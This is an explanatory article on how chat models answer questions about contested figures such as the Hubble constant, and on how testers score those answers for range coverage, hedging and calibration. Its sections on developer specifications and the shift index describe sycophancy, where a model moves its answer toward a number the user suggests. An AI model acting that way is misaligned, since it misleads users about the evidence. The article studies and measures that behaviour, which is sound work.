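# How language models answer questions about contested scientific estimates

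## Contested estimates and what a good answer to one contains

A contested estimate is a quantity for which credible published values differ by more than their stated errors, or depend on a disputed method or definition. Such quantities appear in cosmology, climate science, medicine and the study of wars. People now ask chat models about them. These are programs, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, trained on very large amounts of text to write answers. An answer may give the range of published values or a single figure, and it may change when the user mentions a number of their own. The Hubble constant, the present expansion rate of the universe, is one of the best documented cases and illustrates most of the difficulties.

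Astronomers express the Hubble constant in kilometres per second per megaparsec (km/s/Mpc). A value of 70 means that galaxies recede, on average, 70 km/s faster for each additional megaparsec (about 3.26 million light years) of distance from us.

One way to estimate the number uses the cosmic microwave background (CMB), light from the universe's first few hundred thousand years. Telescopes measure the angular size of a pattern in that light. Cosmologists calculate the pattern's physical size from theory, then project the universe's expansion forward from that time to today. Feeney, Mortlock and Dalmasso (2017) explain in *Clarifying the Hubble constant tension with a Bayesian hierarchical model* that this last step requires assuming a history of expansion, usually the one in ΛCDM, the standard model of cosmology. The CMB value is therefore a very precise extrapolation. In *SPT-3G D1*, Camphuis,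 Quan and colleagues (2025) combined data from the South Pole Telescope, the Planck satellite and the Atacama Cosmology Telescope to get 67.19 ± 0.38.

The other route measures distances in the nearby universe, in steps that astronomers call the distance ladder. They first use geometry to measure the distances to a few close galaxies, for example from the orbits of gas clouds around a central black hole. They use those distances to calculate the true brightness of certain stars, such as pulsating Cepheids, or red giants at the point where they abruptly stop brightening. They then use the same kinds of stars in farther galaxies to calibrate a type of supernova visible at distances where cosmic expansion dominates a galaxy's motion. Casertano, Anand and colleagues (2025), in *The Local Distance Network*, combined many such measurements. They met at a workshop in Bern, voted on which distance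 indicators to trust most before anyone calculated a result, and obtained 73.50 ± 0.81.

To express the gap, physicists divide the difference by the combined error:

(73.50 − 67.19) / √(0.81² + 0.38²) ≈ 7.1

They write this as 7.1σ and call the disagreement the Hubble tension. If both errors were complete and followed a bell curve, chance would almost never produce a gap that large. However, Feeney and his co-authors cautioned about such counts. In 2017 the gap stood at 2.8σ in one comparison, which sounds close to conclusive, but their fuller calculation gave odds of at worst 10 to 1 against the standard model. Both values have moved since then, but the caution still applies because a σ count depends on the far tails of the error distributions, where the bell curve is least reliable.

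Some careful measurements fall in between. The Carnegie-Chicago Hubble Program, which disputes parts of the higher result, finds 70.39, with error components that combine to about 1.9. In *TDCOSMO 2026*, Birrer, Cappellari and colleagues (2026) measured distances without the ladder, using time delays between the images of eleven quasars. Each quasar appears several times in the sky because a galaxy in front bends its light. Their result of 71.1, with an error of about 2.4 either way, is roughly 1.7 of its own error bars above the CMB value and one below the ladder value. They write that this precision cannot yet settle the debate by itself.

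The ladder itself has critics. The Bern group's paper has "community consensus" in its subtitle, but ten months later Efstathiou (2026) wrote in *Late Time Dynamical Dark Energy and the CMB-Distance Ladder Tension* that there is not yet a consensus on the ladder measurements. His own fit to Cepheid distances in 17 galaxies gave 75.0 ± 1.1 km/s/Mpc. One variant of the fit came out 1.7 km/s/Mpc above the Bern group's value, more than twice the error they quote, so he questions their error budget. He doubts the size of the error bar more than the existence of the gap, since his fit also conflicts with the CMB at about 7σ.

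### Four kinds of contest

Two methods, each with its own instruments and assumptions, give conflicting values for the Hubble constant, and no expert body has combined the results into one figure that both camps accept. An answer that gives only one value therefore favors one camp.

For climate sensitivity, an expert body has already combined the evidence. Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming of the Earth's surface after a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. Researchers estimate it from the instrumental record, ancient climates, and the physics of clouds and other feedbacks. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change weighed these lines of evidence together in its 2021 report and gave a best estimate of 3 °C, a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C and a very likely range of 2 to 5 °C. In the report, "likely" means a chance of at least two in three. The panel's 2013 report gave a likely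 range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C and no best estimate. When such an assessment exists, a chat model can report its range, but it should use the most recent one.

Other figures depend on what researchers count. The World Health Organization projected in 2006 that radiation from the Chernobyl accident might eventually kill about 4,000 of the roughly 600,000 most exposed people. Including several million residents of less contaminated areas raised the projection to about 9,000. The two totals are consistent because they cover different populations. Both rely on a formula that estimates the risk at low doses from the risk observed at high doses, and radiation scientists disagree about that formula.

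Estimates of war deaths also depend on definitions. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program recognises an armed conflict only if it causes at least 25 battle-related deaths in a calendar year. *The Underreported Death Toll of Wars* (Vesco, Randahl and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work on Colombia, where the program's count was low largely because its definition at the time excluded attacks on civilians and the activities of illegal paramilitary groups. Estimates can also differ for other reasons. Those of excess deaths in the war in Bosnia-Herzegovina range from about 25,000 to 329,000, and the paper attributes much of the spread in such estimates to missing information, double counting and poor sources. A model would therefore be wrong to attribute the Bosnian range to definitions alone.

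The last kind is the revised estimate, a quantity whose accepted value has been replaced by a later one. For decades textbooks and articles repeated that bacteria in the human body outnumber human cells ten to one. Sender, Fuchs and Milo recounted in 2016 and found about 38 trillion bacteria and 30 trillion human cells, a ratio near 1.3 to 1, which overturns the claim people remember. The old figure came from a rough calculation in the 1970s, and nobody has defended it with better data. Much smaller revisions happen all the time. For example, the Bern group compared its result with a CMB value of 67.24 ± 0.35 from an earlier version of the South Pole Telescope paper. The April 2026 version has 67.19 ± 0.38, a change that matters only within the field.

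### How a chat model arrives at a figure

A chat model begins as a program that predicts text. Engineers train it on a large share of the written web, along with books, papers and code, adjusting billions of internal numbers so that it assigns a higher probability to the word fragment, or token, that comes next. After the words "the Hubble constant is about", the trained model might spread its probability over 67, 70 and 73, in proportions that depend on how often and in what contexts those figures appeared in its training text. In post-training, developers adjust the model towards sample answers that people have written and towards answers that raters or automatic checks prefer, which shapes its tone, the length of its answers and how readily it adds caveats. The model produces an answer by drawing one token at a time from its probabilities, a step called sampling, so two people who ask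 the same question can receive different figures. Many products also use retrieval, which means that they run a search first and add the documents it finds to the model's input.

### Three meanings of "uncertain"

A sentence such as "the value is uncertain" can refer to three separate things, and a chat model's answer often leaves open which.

The ± sign expresses error within one study, and it covers only the sources of error that the researchers thought of and could quantify. In *CosmoVerse Data Challenge*, Li, Di Valentino and colleagues (2026) had participants measure the Hubble constant from red giant stars using public data. Participants all used the same analysis notebook and supernova data, but chose their own star catalogues, galaxies and measurement settings. The 26 submissions had a median of 77.10 and a standard deviation of 7.38, about 3.4 times the error that a typical submission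 quoted. Many participants were trainees, and Li and colleagues warn that the scatter is not an estimate of the error in published work. But the exercise does show that reasonable-looking choices within a single method can move a result much further than its stated error allows.

Disagreement between studies is a separate problem that more precision does not resolve. The standard method for averaging two measurements weights each by one over its squared error. For the CMB value of 67.19 ± 0.38 and the ladder value of 73.50 ± 0.81, this gives 68.3 ± 0.3. The average has a smaller error than either input, yet it lies three error bars above the CMB value and more than six below the ladder value. The method is valid only if both studies measure the same thing and state their errors accurately, which is the point in dispute.

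The last meaning concerns the model's own ignorance of the literature. After training, the model may split probability between 73.0, the ladder value of 2022, and 73.5, the more recent one, or it may have half-learned a figure that no astronomer published. A search can correct this ignorance, but it can't resolve the disagreement between 67 and 73, since a good search returns both.

A model that could accurately reproduce every published value of the Hubble constant, with its method, authors and date, should still give a range when a user asks for the constant. Answering only "73" would mislead the user, because cosmologists have not settled on that value. The range describes the state of cosmology. The speed of light in a vacuum, by contrast, is defined as exactly 299,792,458 metres per second, so a range for it would only reflect gaps in the model's training.

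Suppose someone asks a model the same question ten times and gets 67 in half the answers and 73 in the rest. The model may have learned accurately that the field is split, or it may have learned the numbers poorly, and the answers alone may not show which. A single answer doesn't show the split at all, because sampling produces only one of the possible answers.

### What to put in the answer

A good answer about a contested quantity gives the range of credible values, the reason they differ, and the date of the figures. If one value has better support, the answer should identify it. For the Hubble constant, this takes only a few lines. As of late 2026, measurements from the early universe give about 67 km/s/Mpc, and most measurements from the nearby universe give about 73, with some near 70 or 71. The gap exceeds the stated errors, and nobody has established why.

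The range should include only credible estimates, because one that covered every published number would be useless. When Birrer and colleagues compared their result with others, they kept only single measurements with a precision of 5% or better, and a similar rule would work for a chat model too. The 77.10 from the data challenge appears in the abstract of a recent paper on the Hubble constant, where retrieval will easily find it, but the same abstract states that the submissions do not amount to a combined determination of the constant. An answer that widened the range to 77 on that basis would misrepresent the literature, even though it quoted the number correctly.

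The cause of a disagreement can also be disputed. In *On dataset tensions and signatures of new cosmological physics*, Cortês and Liddle (2024) list the possible causes: a statistical fluke, omitted or underestimated errors, mistakes in the analysis software, or a wrong model of the universe. They cite a poll of 59 people at an astronomy symposium in April 2023, in which 36 blamed the standard model, 18 blamed errors in the stellar measurements and 5 blamed errors in the CMB data. Cortês and Liddle suspect measurement error. The Planck data constrain the standard model's parameters very tightly, so they argue that new physics would have to take an unlikely form to go unnoticed in those data and show up only in comparison with a local measurement. Casertano and colleagues find hidden errors in several independent methods increasingly hard to reconcile with observation. The lensing result modestly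 supports them, because a combination of nearby-universe measurements that doesn't use the distance ladder still conflicts with Planck at 2.7σ. An accurate summary is that nobody has established the cause. A model that announced new physics would be presenting the majority view at one symposium as a finding.

The date of an estimate matters because the size of the disagreement changes over time. *The Hubble tension* (2026), a review of the past decade, traces the modern measurements back to a value of 72 ± 8 from the Hubble Space Telescope around 2000. Later measurements gave 70.5 ± 1.6 from a CMB satellite that preceded Planck and 73.8 ± 2.4 from the distance ladder. Those two values differ by little more than their combined error, and the review notes that they raised no suspicion. At that time, "a bit over 70" was a good answer. The gap opened in 2013, when the Planck satellite gave a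 value of 67.3 ± 1.2. A model's training data includes text from all of these periods, much of it undated.

A single figure is the right answer in several situations. The user may ask for a particular result, such as Planck's, which is 67.4 ± 0.5. A newer estimate may have replaced an older one, as with the bacterial cells, and the answer should then give the new ratio and at most mention the old one. A student may need a value for an exercise that only tests the method. Or the difference between estimates may be too small to matter for the user's purpose. The gap between 67 and 73 is about 9%, which is hardly important for a rough distance to a galaxy but matters enormously for testing a theory. For such a test, Efstathiou would reject the question itself. He argues that anyone testing a cosmological model against the ladder should use the supernova brightness that the ladder calibrates,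 because converting it into a Hubble constant adds assumptions about the expansion.

The length and structure of a good answer depend on the question, which makes answers hard to grade, especially when nobody knows the true value.

### False balance

Ranges and caveats can also mislead by creating false balance. This means presenting a settled question as open, usually by treating a discarded or fringe position as if it had similar evidence to the accepted one. An example is "Estimates of the ratio of bacterial to human cells range from 1 to 1 up to 10 to 1." Both figures have been published, but the 1 to 1 figure is a correction of the 10 to 1 figure, and the sentence presents them as competing estimates. A model that has learned to add "estimates vary" to anything numerical will often make this mistake.

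A good answer also confines the uncertainty to the quantity in dispute, because extending it to settled findings can create false balance. Astronomers who disagree about whether the Hubble constant is closer to 67 or 73 agree that the universe is expanding. Every value in the range for climate sensitivity means that carbon dioxide warms the planet, and even the low end, 2 °C, is a large change.

No rule settles in every case how much weight an answer should give a minority result. The Carnegie-Chicago group's value near 70 is a minority result among ladder measurements. Leaving it out would overstate the agreement, but giving it the same weight as the pooled result would overstate the split. It belongs in the answer, in a clause, because the group publishes its data and methods, other teams include its result in their comparisons, and Efstathiou takes its objections seriously.

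### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic have both put demands of this kind in writing. OpenAI's document is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents as the company's formal framework for how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, the first draft's defaults already included "Express uncertainty" and "Assume an objective point of view", and the company intended the draft to guide the people who carry out post-training. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* introduced a major revision in early 2025, with more emphasis on users' freedom to explore and debate ideas.

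The rules in that revision have ranks. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists "Don't be sycophantic" at user level and "Express uncertainty" at guideline level. Sycophancy here means shifting an answer towards what the user believes or wants, without new evidence. A user-level rule applies until the user explicitly changes it, while context alone can override a guideline, the lowest rank. So, on paper, an OpenAI model should resist adopting a user's preferred number more firmly than it should insist on giving a range. That order seems defensible, since a user who asks for only one figure may have a good reason.

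The Spec's treatment of uncertainty fits some contested estimates poorly. The October 27 version (OpenAI, 2025) lists expressing uncertainty as one way to reduce the impact of the model's errors, alongside avoiding factual mistakes. Uncertainty here means the model's own ignorance. The Spec has also ranked possible answers, with a confident right answer at the top, a hedged right answer below it and a confident wrong answer at the bottom. This ranking works well for the cell ratio, but it has no obvious place for a confident answer of "73" for the Hubble constant, because that answer matches one excellent body of evidence and contradicts another.

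Anthropic's counterpart is the constitution for its Claude models. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic asks Claude to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has, and to follow evidence and sound reasoning even where these conflict with the position of an official body. Anthropic also asks Claude to avoid sycophancy, and says that even-handedness on disputed questions does not justify false balance where the evidence is clear.

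Models follow such documents only partly. *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of 16 models with other language models as judges, gave claude-3-7-sonnet an average of 84% on an earlier version of Anthropic's constitution, and gpt-4.1 an average of 79%. Both models are well over a year old, and the averages cover rules on subjects from regulated advice to political opinion, so they are weak evidence of how either model would handle a disputed number.

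## Scoring an answer when the true value is disputed

An ordinary accuracy test compares each answer with a key. This works for the speed of light, which has one accepted value, but careful measurements of the Hubble constant have given both 67.4 and 73.0. A tester whose key listed only one of these would mark the other wrong, and a tester who accepted both would give full marks to a model that always answered "73" and never mentioned the dispute. Testers therefore score other properties of the answer, such as how many of the published values its range contains. A model can do well on any one of these measures and still answer badly, so a sensible test combines several.

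### Substitutes for a correct answer

The most direct substitute is the share of credible published estimates that fall inside the stated range. Suppose the tester's list for the Hubble constant has five values: 67.19 from the CMB, 70.39 from the Carnegie-Chicago group, 71.1 from lensed quasars, 73.50 from the Bern group and 75.0 from Efstathiou's fit. The answer "72 to 74" contains one of the five, or 20%, and "66 to 75" contains all five. But "67 to 73", a fair summary in round numbers, contains only three, because 73.50 falls just outside. If a value counts as inside when its error bar overlaps the range, the score rises to four out of five.

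The result also depends on which estimates the list includes. The Bern value and Efstathiou's both use Cepheid distances, so a list with both counts some of the same evidence twice. A model can also score well with a useless answer, since "somewhere between 0 and 200" contains every estimate.

Another approach is to list the main positions before the test and check whether the answer names each one. *Open-World Evaluation for Retrieving Diverse Perspectives* (2024) does something similar for search systems, mostly with one supporting and one opposing statement per question. For the Hubble constant, two entries would leave out the results near 70. An answer could also pass this check by naming every position, including discarded ones, so the list should include figures that a good answer would not present as credible, such as the claim that the body has ten bacteria for every human cell.

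Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) automate a version of this check in *ConflictScore*. They split an answer into single claims and compare each one with every source document. A claim is in conflict if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. The simpler of their two scores is the share of claims in conflict, so lower is better. If the sources are one ladder paper and one CMB paper, "the Hubble constant is 73" is in conflict. Earlier methods that pooled the documents would have accepted it, since one paper supports it. "The CMB gives about 67 and the ladder about 73" is not in conflict, because Liu and colleagues count partial support as support to encourage answers of this kind. However, an answer that contains only the claim that the constant describes the expansion of the universe also gets a perfect score.

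A good answer also explains why the sources disagree, which is harder to grade. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) includes instructions for a grader that first decides whether the retrieved sources conflict. Significantly different numbers count as a conflict, but a difference in detail does not. The grader then marks the conflict as missed if the answer blends the sources into one conclusion without qualification. An answer could avoid that mark by adding only "sources differ somewhat" or "the methods differ", which is true of almost every scientific dispute. A stricter test would require the specific reason, which for the Hubble constant means naming the assumptions behind each method.

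### Counting hedges

Hedges are the easiest thing to measure, because a program can count them with a word list. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) had one model search for topics on which another states contested claims as fact. Their program counts an answer as unhedged if it contains no word from the list. They treat a topic as a problem if the share of unhedged answers is significantly above 33%, because they expect a well-calibrated model to hedge on at least 67% of contested questions.

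Under this rule, an answer needs only one listed word to pass. "The Hubble constant is probably 73" would pass, although it leaves out half the evidence. "The CMB gives 67.2, the distance ladder gives 73.5, and the two results conflict" could fail because it states the dispute plainly, without a word like "probably" or "perhaps".

The word lists are rough. The one in *Are the confidence scores of reviewers consistent with the review content?* (2025) includes "if", "can", "clear" and "idea". *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) merged two earlier lists into one list of 536 hedges and had three reviewers label them. The reviewers judged that 386 of the terms signal more uncertainty. Of the other 150 (28%), 46 signal more certainty ("definitely", for example) and 104 do neither.

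A language model can pick out hedging phrases instead, as in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026). One of its examples begins "I'm almost certain I'm wrong, but maybe", where a simple count might treat "almost certain" as confidence in the answer. Even if the model picks out every phrase correctly, people hear different amounts of doubt in the same phrase. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) therefore suggests recording the spread of readers' judgments as well as their average.

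### Coverage and the interval score

Coverage is the share of a model's stated ranges that contain the reference value. It applies to a whole set of questions, unlike the share of published estimates, which applies to one answer. About 90% of the ranges a model labels as 90% ranges should contain the reference value. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) reports that, on estimation questions with known answers, only about 65% of the ranges labelled 99% contained the reference value.

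Coverage alone is not a sufficient test. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) points out that a model whose ranges run from minus infinity to plus infinity has perfect coverage. A model can also reach almost exactly 90% coverage by giving an absurdly wide range on nine questions out of ten and an absurdly narrow one on the tenth. Calibration of stated confidence has the same weakness. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) shows that a model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated. But a user can't use that confidence to decide which answers to trust.

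The interval score, which the statistician Robert Winkler proposed in 1972, adds a cost for width. For a range from L to U it is

(U − L) + (2/α) × the distance from the reference value to the range

Here α is one minus the stated confidence, so a 90% range has α = 0.1 and a multiplier of 20. The distance is zero if the reference value lies inside the range. *FinBench* (2026) applies the score to financial forecasts and calls the two faults the score penalises "cowardice" and "recklessness".

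A tester can score each range for the Hubble constant twice, once against the distance ladder's value of 73.0 and once against Planck's 67.4. The range 72–74 contains 73.0, so its first score is its width, 2. Its lower end is 4.6 above 67.4, so its second score is 2 + 20 × 4.6 = 94.

| Stated 90% range | Score against 73.0 | Score against 67.4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72–74 | 2 | 94 | 48 |
| 66–75 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
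| 67.4–73.0 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 0–200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |

The useless range scores worst, and 66–75 scores much better than 72–74. But the best-scoring range in the table ends exactly at the two reference values, with no allowance for the error in either measurement. This happens because the tester treated each published value as exact. Drawing many reference values from within each study's error bars would remove most of that range's advantage.

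The mean also gives the two values equal weight, which is a judgment about cosmology. If the tester gives the CMB value a weight w, the range 72–74 scores 2 + 92w on average and beats 66–75 only when w is below about 0.08. A tester would therefore prefer the narrow range only if they were nearly certain that the ladder value is right.

In forecasting, the actual outcome supplies the reference value. Qin and Andriushchenko use the interval score there because it is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. A disputed constant has no outcome to score against, so a model gets its best score by matching the tester's summary of the field. The score also requires a confidence level, which ordinary chat answers seldom state. A tester has to ask for "a 90% range", from which the model can infer that a single figure won't do. If the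 model gives several ranges, say at 50% and 90%, they can be combined with a weighted version of the score, which *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) describes.

Scores in different units or of very different sizes can't go into one average. Suppose a model gives 50,000–100,000 as its 90% range for excess deaths in the Bosnian war, and the tester scores it against the highest published figure, 329,000. The interval score is 4.63 million, so the score of 94 for the Hubble constant would barely affect an average of the two. Qin and Andriushchenko solve this by taking the logarithm of the range and of the reference value before scoring. The Bosnian answer then scores 24.5 and the Hubble answer 1.35, because the first is wrong by a factor of more than three and the second by about 7%.

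### Measuring movement towards a suggested number

The shift index measures how far an answer follows a number that the user mentions. The tester asks the question once with a low suggested value and once with a high one, then divides the change in the answer by the change in the suggestion. If users suggest 67 and 73 and the model answers 69 and 72, the index is

(72 − 69) / (73 − 67) = 3/6 = 0.5

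An index of 0 means that the answer did not move, and 1 means that it moved as far as the suggestion did.

Because the index is based on averages, very different behaviour can produce the same value. Suppose the model answers 71 without a suggestion. If half of its answers repeat the user's number and the other half stay at 71, the averages are again 69 and 72 and the index is again 0.5, even though no single answer moved halfway. Testers should therefore look at the individual answers too. The index also doesn't measure accuracy, so a model that answered "50" to everyone would score 0, the best possible score.

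For quantities that span orders of magnitude, Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, uses logarithms, adapting an index that Jacowitz and Kahneman published in 1995 to measure anchoring in people:

(ln high answer − ln low answer) / (ln high suggestion − ln low suggestion)

If the suggested figures for the Bosnian deaths are 25,000 and 329,000, the plain index is 0.16 when the answer doubles from 50,000 to 100,000, but 0.49 when it doubles from 150,000 to 300,000. The logarithmic index is 0.27 in both cases, which makes more sense for estimates that differ by factors.

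Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, apply the same idea to a model that reads several sources, one of which disagrees with the rest. Their Source Preference Index is

(ŷ − c) / (a − c)

where ŷ is the model's answer, a is the value from the source under study and c is the average of the other sources. If three sources average 67, a fourth says 73 and the model answers 70, the index is 3/6 = 0.5. A value of 0 means that the model followed the other sources, and 1 means that it followed the one.

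An answer can have an index of 0.5 even if the model did not split the difference. For the Hubble constant, 70 is also close to the Carnegie-Chicago value, which the model may remember from training. The index is unstable when a and c are close together, because a small change in the answer then changes it a lot. It also doesn't measure how much influence the source deserved. Pradhan and Goley get around this by keeping the numbers fixed and changing only how the source presents its claim, for example by adding a description of its methods. Any consistent difference in the index then comes from the presentation.

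### Building a fair test

A fair test begins with a neutral question, such as "What is the Hubble constant?", and adds versions that differ only in the estimate the user suggests, such as "I think it's about 67" or "I think it's about 73". Madras and colleagues instruct the model that writes their test questions to keep them natural and never to demand the behaviour being tested, so a question about a contested claim may not include "do not hedge". By the same logic, the neutral version should not include a request for a range.

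The framing of the number also matters, because a model may have good reason to move towards some numbers. Jhang asks each question without any number, then with a high and a low number described as randomly generated, and then with the same two numbers attributed to a reliable reference source. The difference between the two indices shows how much the label adds. Testing for sycophancy requires another version that presents the number as the user's own opinion. Each question should start a new conversation, as in Jhang's study, because a model that has just answered 67 may repeat that number.

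One answer per version of a question is not enough, because a model's answer can vary from sample to sample. Matta and colleagues draw 16 answers per question. If a model's answers split evenly between 67 and 73, the share of 73s in a sample of 16 has a standard error of 12.5 percentage points, so it could easily be anything from 25% to 75%. Detecting a small shift takes many more answers or questions.

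A tester also needs to vary the wording. Matta and colleagues asked for 1,500 facts in two wordings each and measured confidence by the agreement among 16 answers. This measure changed by 0.163 on average between wordings. They attribute the change to sampling answers separately for each wording, so a tester who used few answers could mistake chance for an effect of wording.

The list of published values should have a date, and each entry should give the method, the stated error and the reason for including it. The tester should finalize the list before seeing any answers. Otherwise, the tester may be tempted to add a value that a favoured model mentioned or drop one that it missed. The date also lets the tester distinguish a model that leaves out a result from one whose training ended before the result came out.

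The statistical test should also be fixed in advance. Madras and colleagues require this for every pattern their system investigates, then check each reported pattern on 100 fresh questions. They found that 40% to 95% of the patterns reported by methods without such controls failed the check. Against a baseline of 33%, about 42 of 100 answers must be unhedged to reach conventional significance, so a few screenshots of a model changing its answer are weak evidence that it does so regularly.

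### Checking the grader

Researchers often use a second language model as the grader because people are slow and expensive, but these models also make errors. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had models rate the same response ten times, and even the most stable ones gave their most common rating only 70–80% of the time. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that adding hedges or confident phrases to an answer can change the grader's verdict, a serious fault in a test of hedging, though stronger models were less susceptible. A grader may also judge how certain a text is by its subject. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) raises this possibility about a model that rated mathematical papers as more certain than work in the humanities.

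When Pradhan and Goley asked six models to review statistical claims, all six criticised every valid claim as well as the flawed ones. Counting criticisms was therefore uninformative, so they gave credit only when a model identified the specific flaw. A grader that checks whether an answer explains the Hubble tension needs the same restriction.

The standard remedy is to have people grade a sample of the same answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses such a sample to estimate the grader's sensitivity, the share of good answers it accepts, and its specificity, the share of bad answers it rejects. Suppose these are 0.9 and 0.8, and 30% of a model's answers really name both camps. The grader accepts 27% of all answers correctly and another 14% by mistake, so it reports 41%. The tester can work backwards:

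(0.41 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.21/0.7 = 0.30

If the grader is barely better than chance, the divisor is close to zero and the corrected figure is unreliable. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that a grader may be more accurate on one model's answers than on another's, so using one shared correction to compare models needs justification. When two models are nearly tied, even a modest leftover bias can put the wrong one ahead.

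People may also disagree on the grade. One reader may accept "values vary by method" as an explanation of why estimates differ and another may not, and both can defend their choice. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) deals with such cases, where reducing the human ratings to one verdict per answer discards information about how the raters disagreed.

The reference labels need checking as well. Liu and colleagues inspected 50 cases where their grader disagreed with the test set's labels. In 28 of them the labels were wrong or unclear, sometimes because an answer had gone out of date. In another 11, a single document contained statements on both sides, as a review of the Hubble tension does when it gives both 67 and 73.

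## How many published figures become one answer

The Hubble constant appears in a model's training text as 67, 67.4, 70, 73 and many other figures, but a short answer often contains only one. Training gives each figure a probability, post-training changes those probabilities, and sampling picks a figure each time someone asks.

### From text to probabilities

Suppose the training text contains 100 passages that begin "The Hubble constant is about", and that 60 of them continue with 67 and 40 with 73. At each passage the training program looks up the probability that the model gave to the actual next token and applies a penalty, the negative logarithm of that probability. If the model gives 67 a probability p and 73 the rest, the average penalty is

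−0.6 ln p − 0.4 ln(1 − p)

The average penalty is lowest at p = 0.6, where it equals 0.67. For a model that was almost sure of 67, with p = 0.99, it would be 1.85. Training therefore pushes the probabilities towards the frequencies in the text. It does not push the model towards the weighted mean of 69.4, because none of the passages contains that figure.

The frequencies show how often people repeated a figure, which is a poor guide to the evidence behind it. A value from a press release that 200 news sites copied can outweigh one from a careful paper that few people quoted. The count also includes values that later work has replaced.

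Real training text rarely repeats one sentence a hundred times, so the model generalises from similar sentences, and the surrounding words shift the probability of each figure. After "the Planck satellite measured a Hubble constant of", nearly all the probability should go to 67. The language and tone of a question can also shift the probabilities, even when they are irrelevant to the quantity.

The way a model splits numbers into tokens can also affect its answer. Suppose a model writes one digit at a time and assigns a probability of 45% to 67, 35% to 73 and 20% to 70. The probability that the first digit is 7 is then 55%. If the model always picks the most probable token, it will write 7 and then 3, even though 67 is the most probable complete figure.

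All of this assumes that the model has seen the figures often enough to learn them. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025; revised version in *Nature*, May 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues show that writing valid statements is at least as hard as telling them from false ones, so errors are unavoidable where the training text offers no pattern to learn from. In a simplified setting, the share of invented answers is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should invent at least about 20% of birthdays.

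By this argument, a model should be reliable on the Hubble constant values 67 and 73, and much less reliable on the death toll of a single attack on a village. The proof divides all statements into valid ones and errors, and assumes that the training text contains no errors. "The Hubble constant is 73" doesn't clearly belong to either class. The theorem therefore explains invented figures better than it explains the choice between two published ones.

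### One answer and ten answers

A model that has learned to answer 67 with 60% probability and 73 with 40% probability will probably give 67 to a user who asks once. The user cannot tell from that answer whether its probability was 60% or 99%.

Once the model has produced a figure, the rest of the answer tends to fit it, because the model chooses each token based on all the text before it, including its own output. In the training text, 73 usually appears near "Cepheids" and "supernovae", and 67 near "Planck", so an answer that starts with 73 will tend to describe the distance ladder next. That description reads like the reason for choosing 73, but the model produced the figure first. Many current models write out some reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning may mention both figures, but the models produce it by sampling too.

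If a model answers with one figure 60% of the time and 73 the other 40%, repeating the question reveals both fairly quickly. The chance of seeing both is 48% in two answers, 72% in three, 91% in five and 99.4% in ten. The proportions are harder to estimate, because ten answers split exactly six to four only a quarter of the time, and 73 is the more frequent answer 17% of the time.

The result also depends on the temperature, a setting that makes sampling more or less random. At temperature T, the model raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to 1. At T = 1 the split stays at 60 to 40, and at T = 0.5 it becomes 69 to 31. At T = 0 the model always takes the most probable token, so all ten answers give 67 and repeating the question doesn't reveal the split.

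Asking a model the same question several times can also reveal that it is guessing. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* describes asking a popular chatbot for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, one of the paper's authors, and getting three different dates, all wrong. Such guesses scatter, while answers about a contested estimate should cluster on the few figures that researchers have published. A user who gets 67, 73, 67 and 73 has some reason to suspect a real dispute, whereas 61, 84, 70 and 66 would be reason to suspect guessing.

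### Repeated questions in practice

The largest test of this kind used true-or-false questions rather than numbers. For *Unstable Intelligence* (2025), Cicek, Ulu and colleagues took 719 hypotheses from 127 articles in marketing and management journals, such as a claim that one feature of an advertisement affects another. They asked ChatGPT ten times, in identical words, whether each hypothesis was true or false, and compared its answers with the articles' findings. They ran the test with GPT-3.5 in mid-2024 and with GPT-5 mini in mid-2025.

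| | GPT-3.5, 2024 | GPT-5 mini, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Right all ten times | 66.3% | 72.9% |
| Wrong all ten times | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| Mixed answers | 19.8% | 13.2% |

The first two rows add up to the consistency rates that Cicek and his co-authors report, 80.2% and 86.8%. The 72.9% is not a consistency rate, because a model that gives the wrong answer all ten times is also consistent. In Washington State University's *AI gets a D*, Cicek says that several hypotheses got five "true" answers and five "false" ones.

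Ten identical answers don't prove that the model could give only one answer. If it has a 95% chance of answering "true" each time, all ten answers will still agree about 60% of the time. A model can also be consistent without being accurate, as it would be if it called every hypothesis true. GPT-5 mini was right about only 16.4% of the hypotheses that the research had failed to support, because it called most of them true.

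The answer key is also limited because it relies on one article's finding being true, which Cicek and colleagues concede nobody can verify for every hypothesis. Where the wider literature is divided, a mixed set of answers might reflect it better than ten matching ones. GPT-5 mini is a small model and more than a year old, so the 13.2% is weak evidence of the rate in current models.

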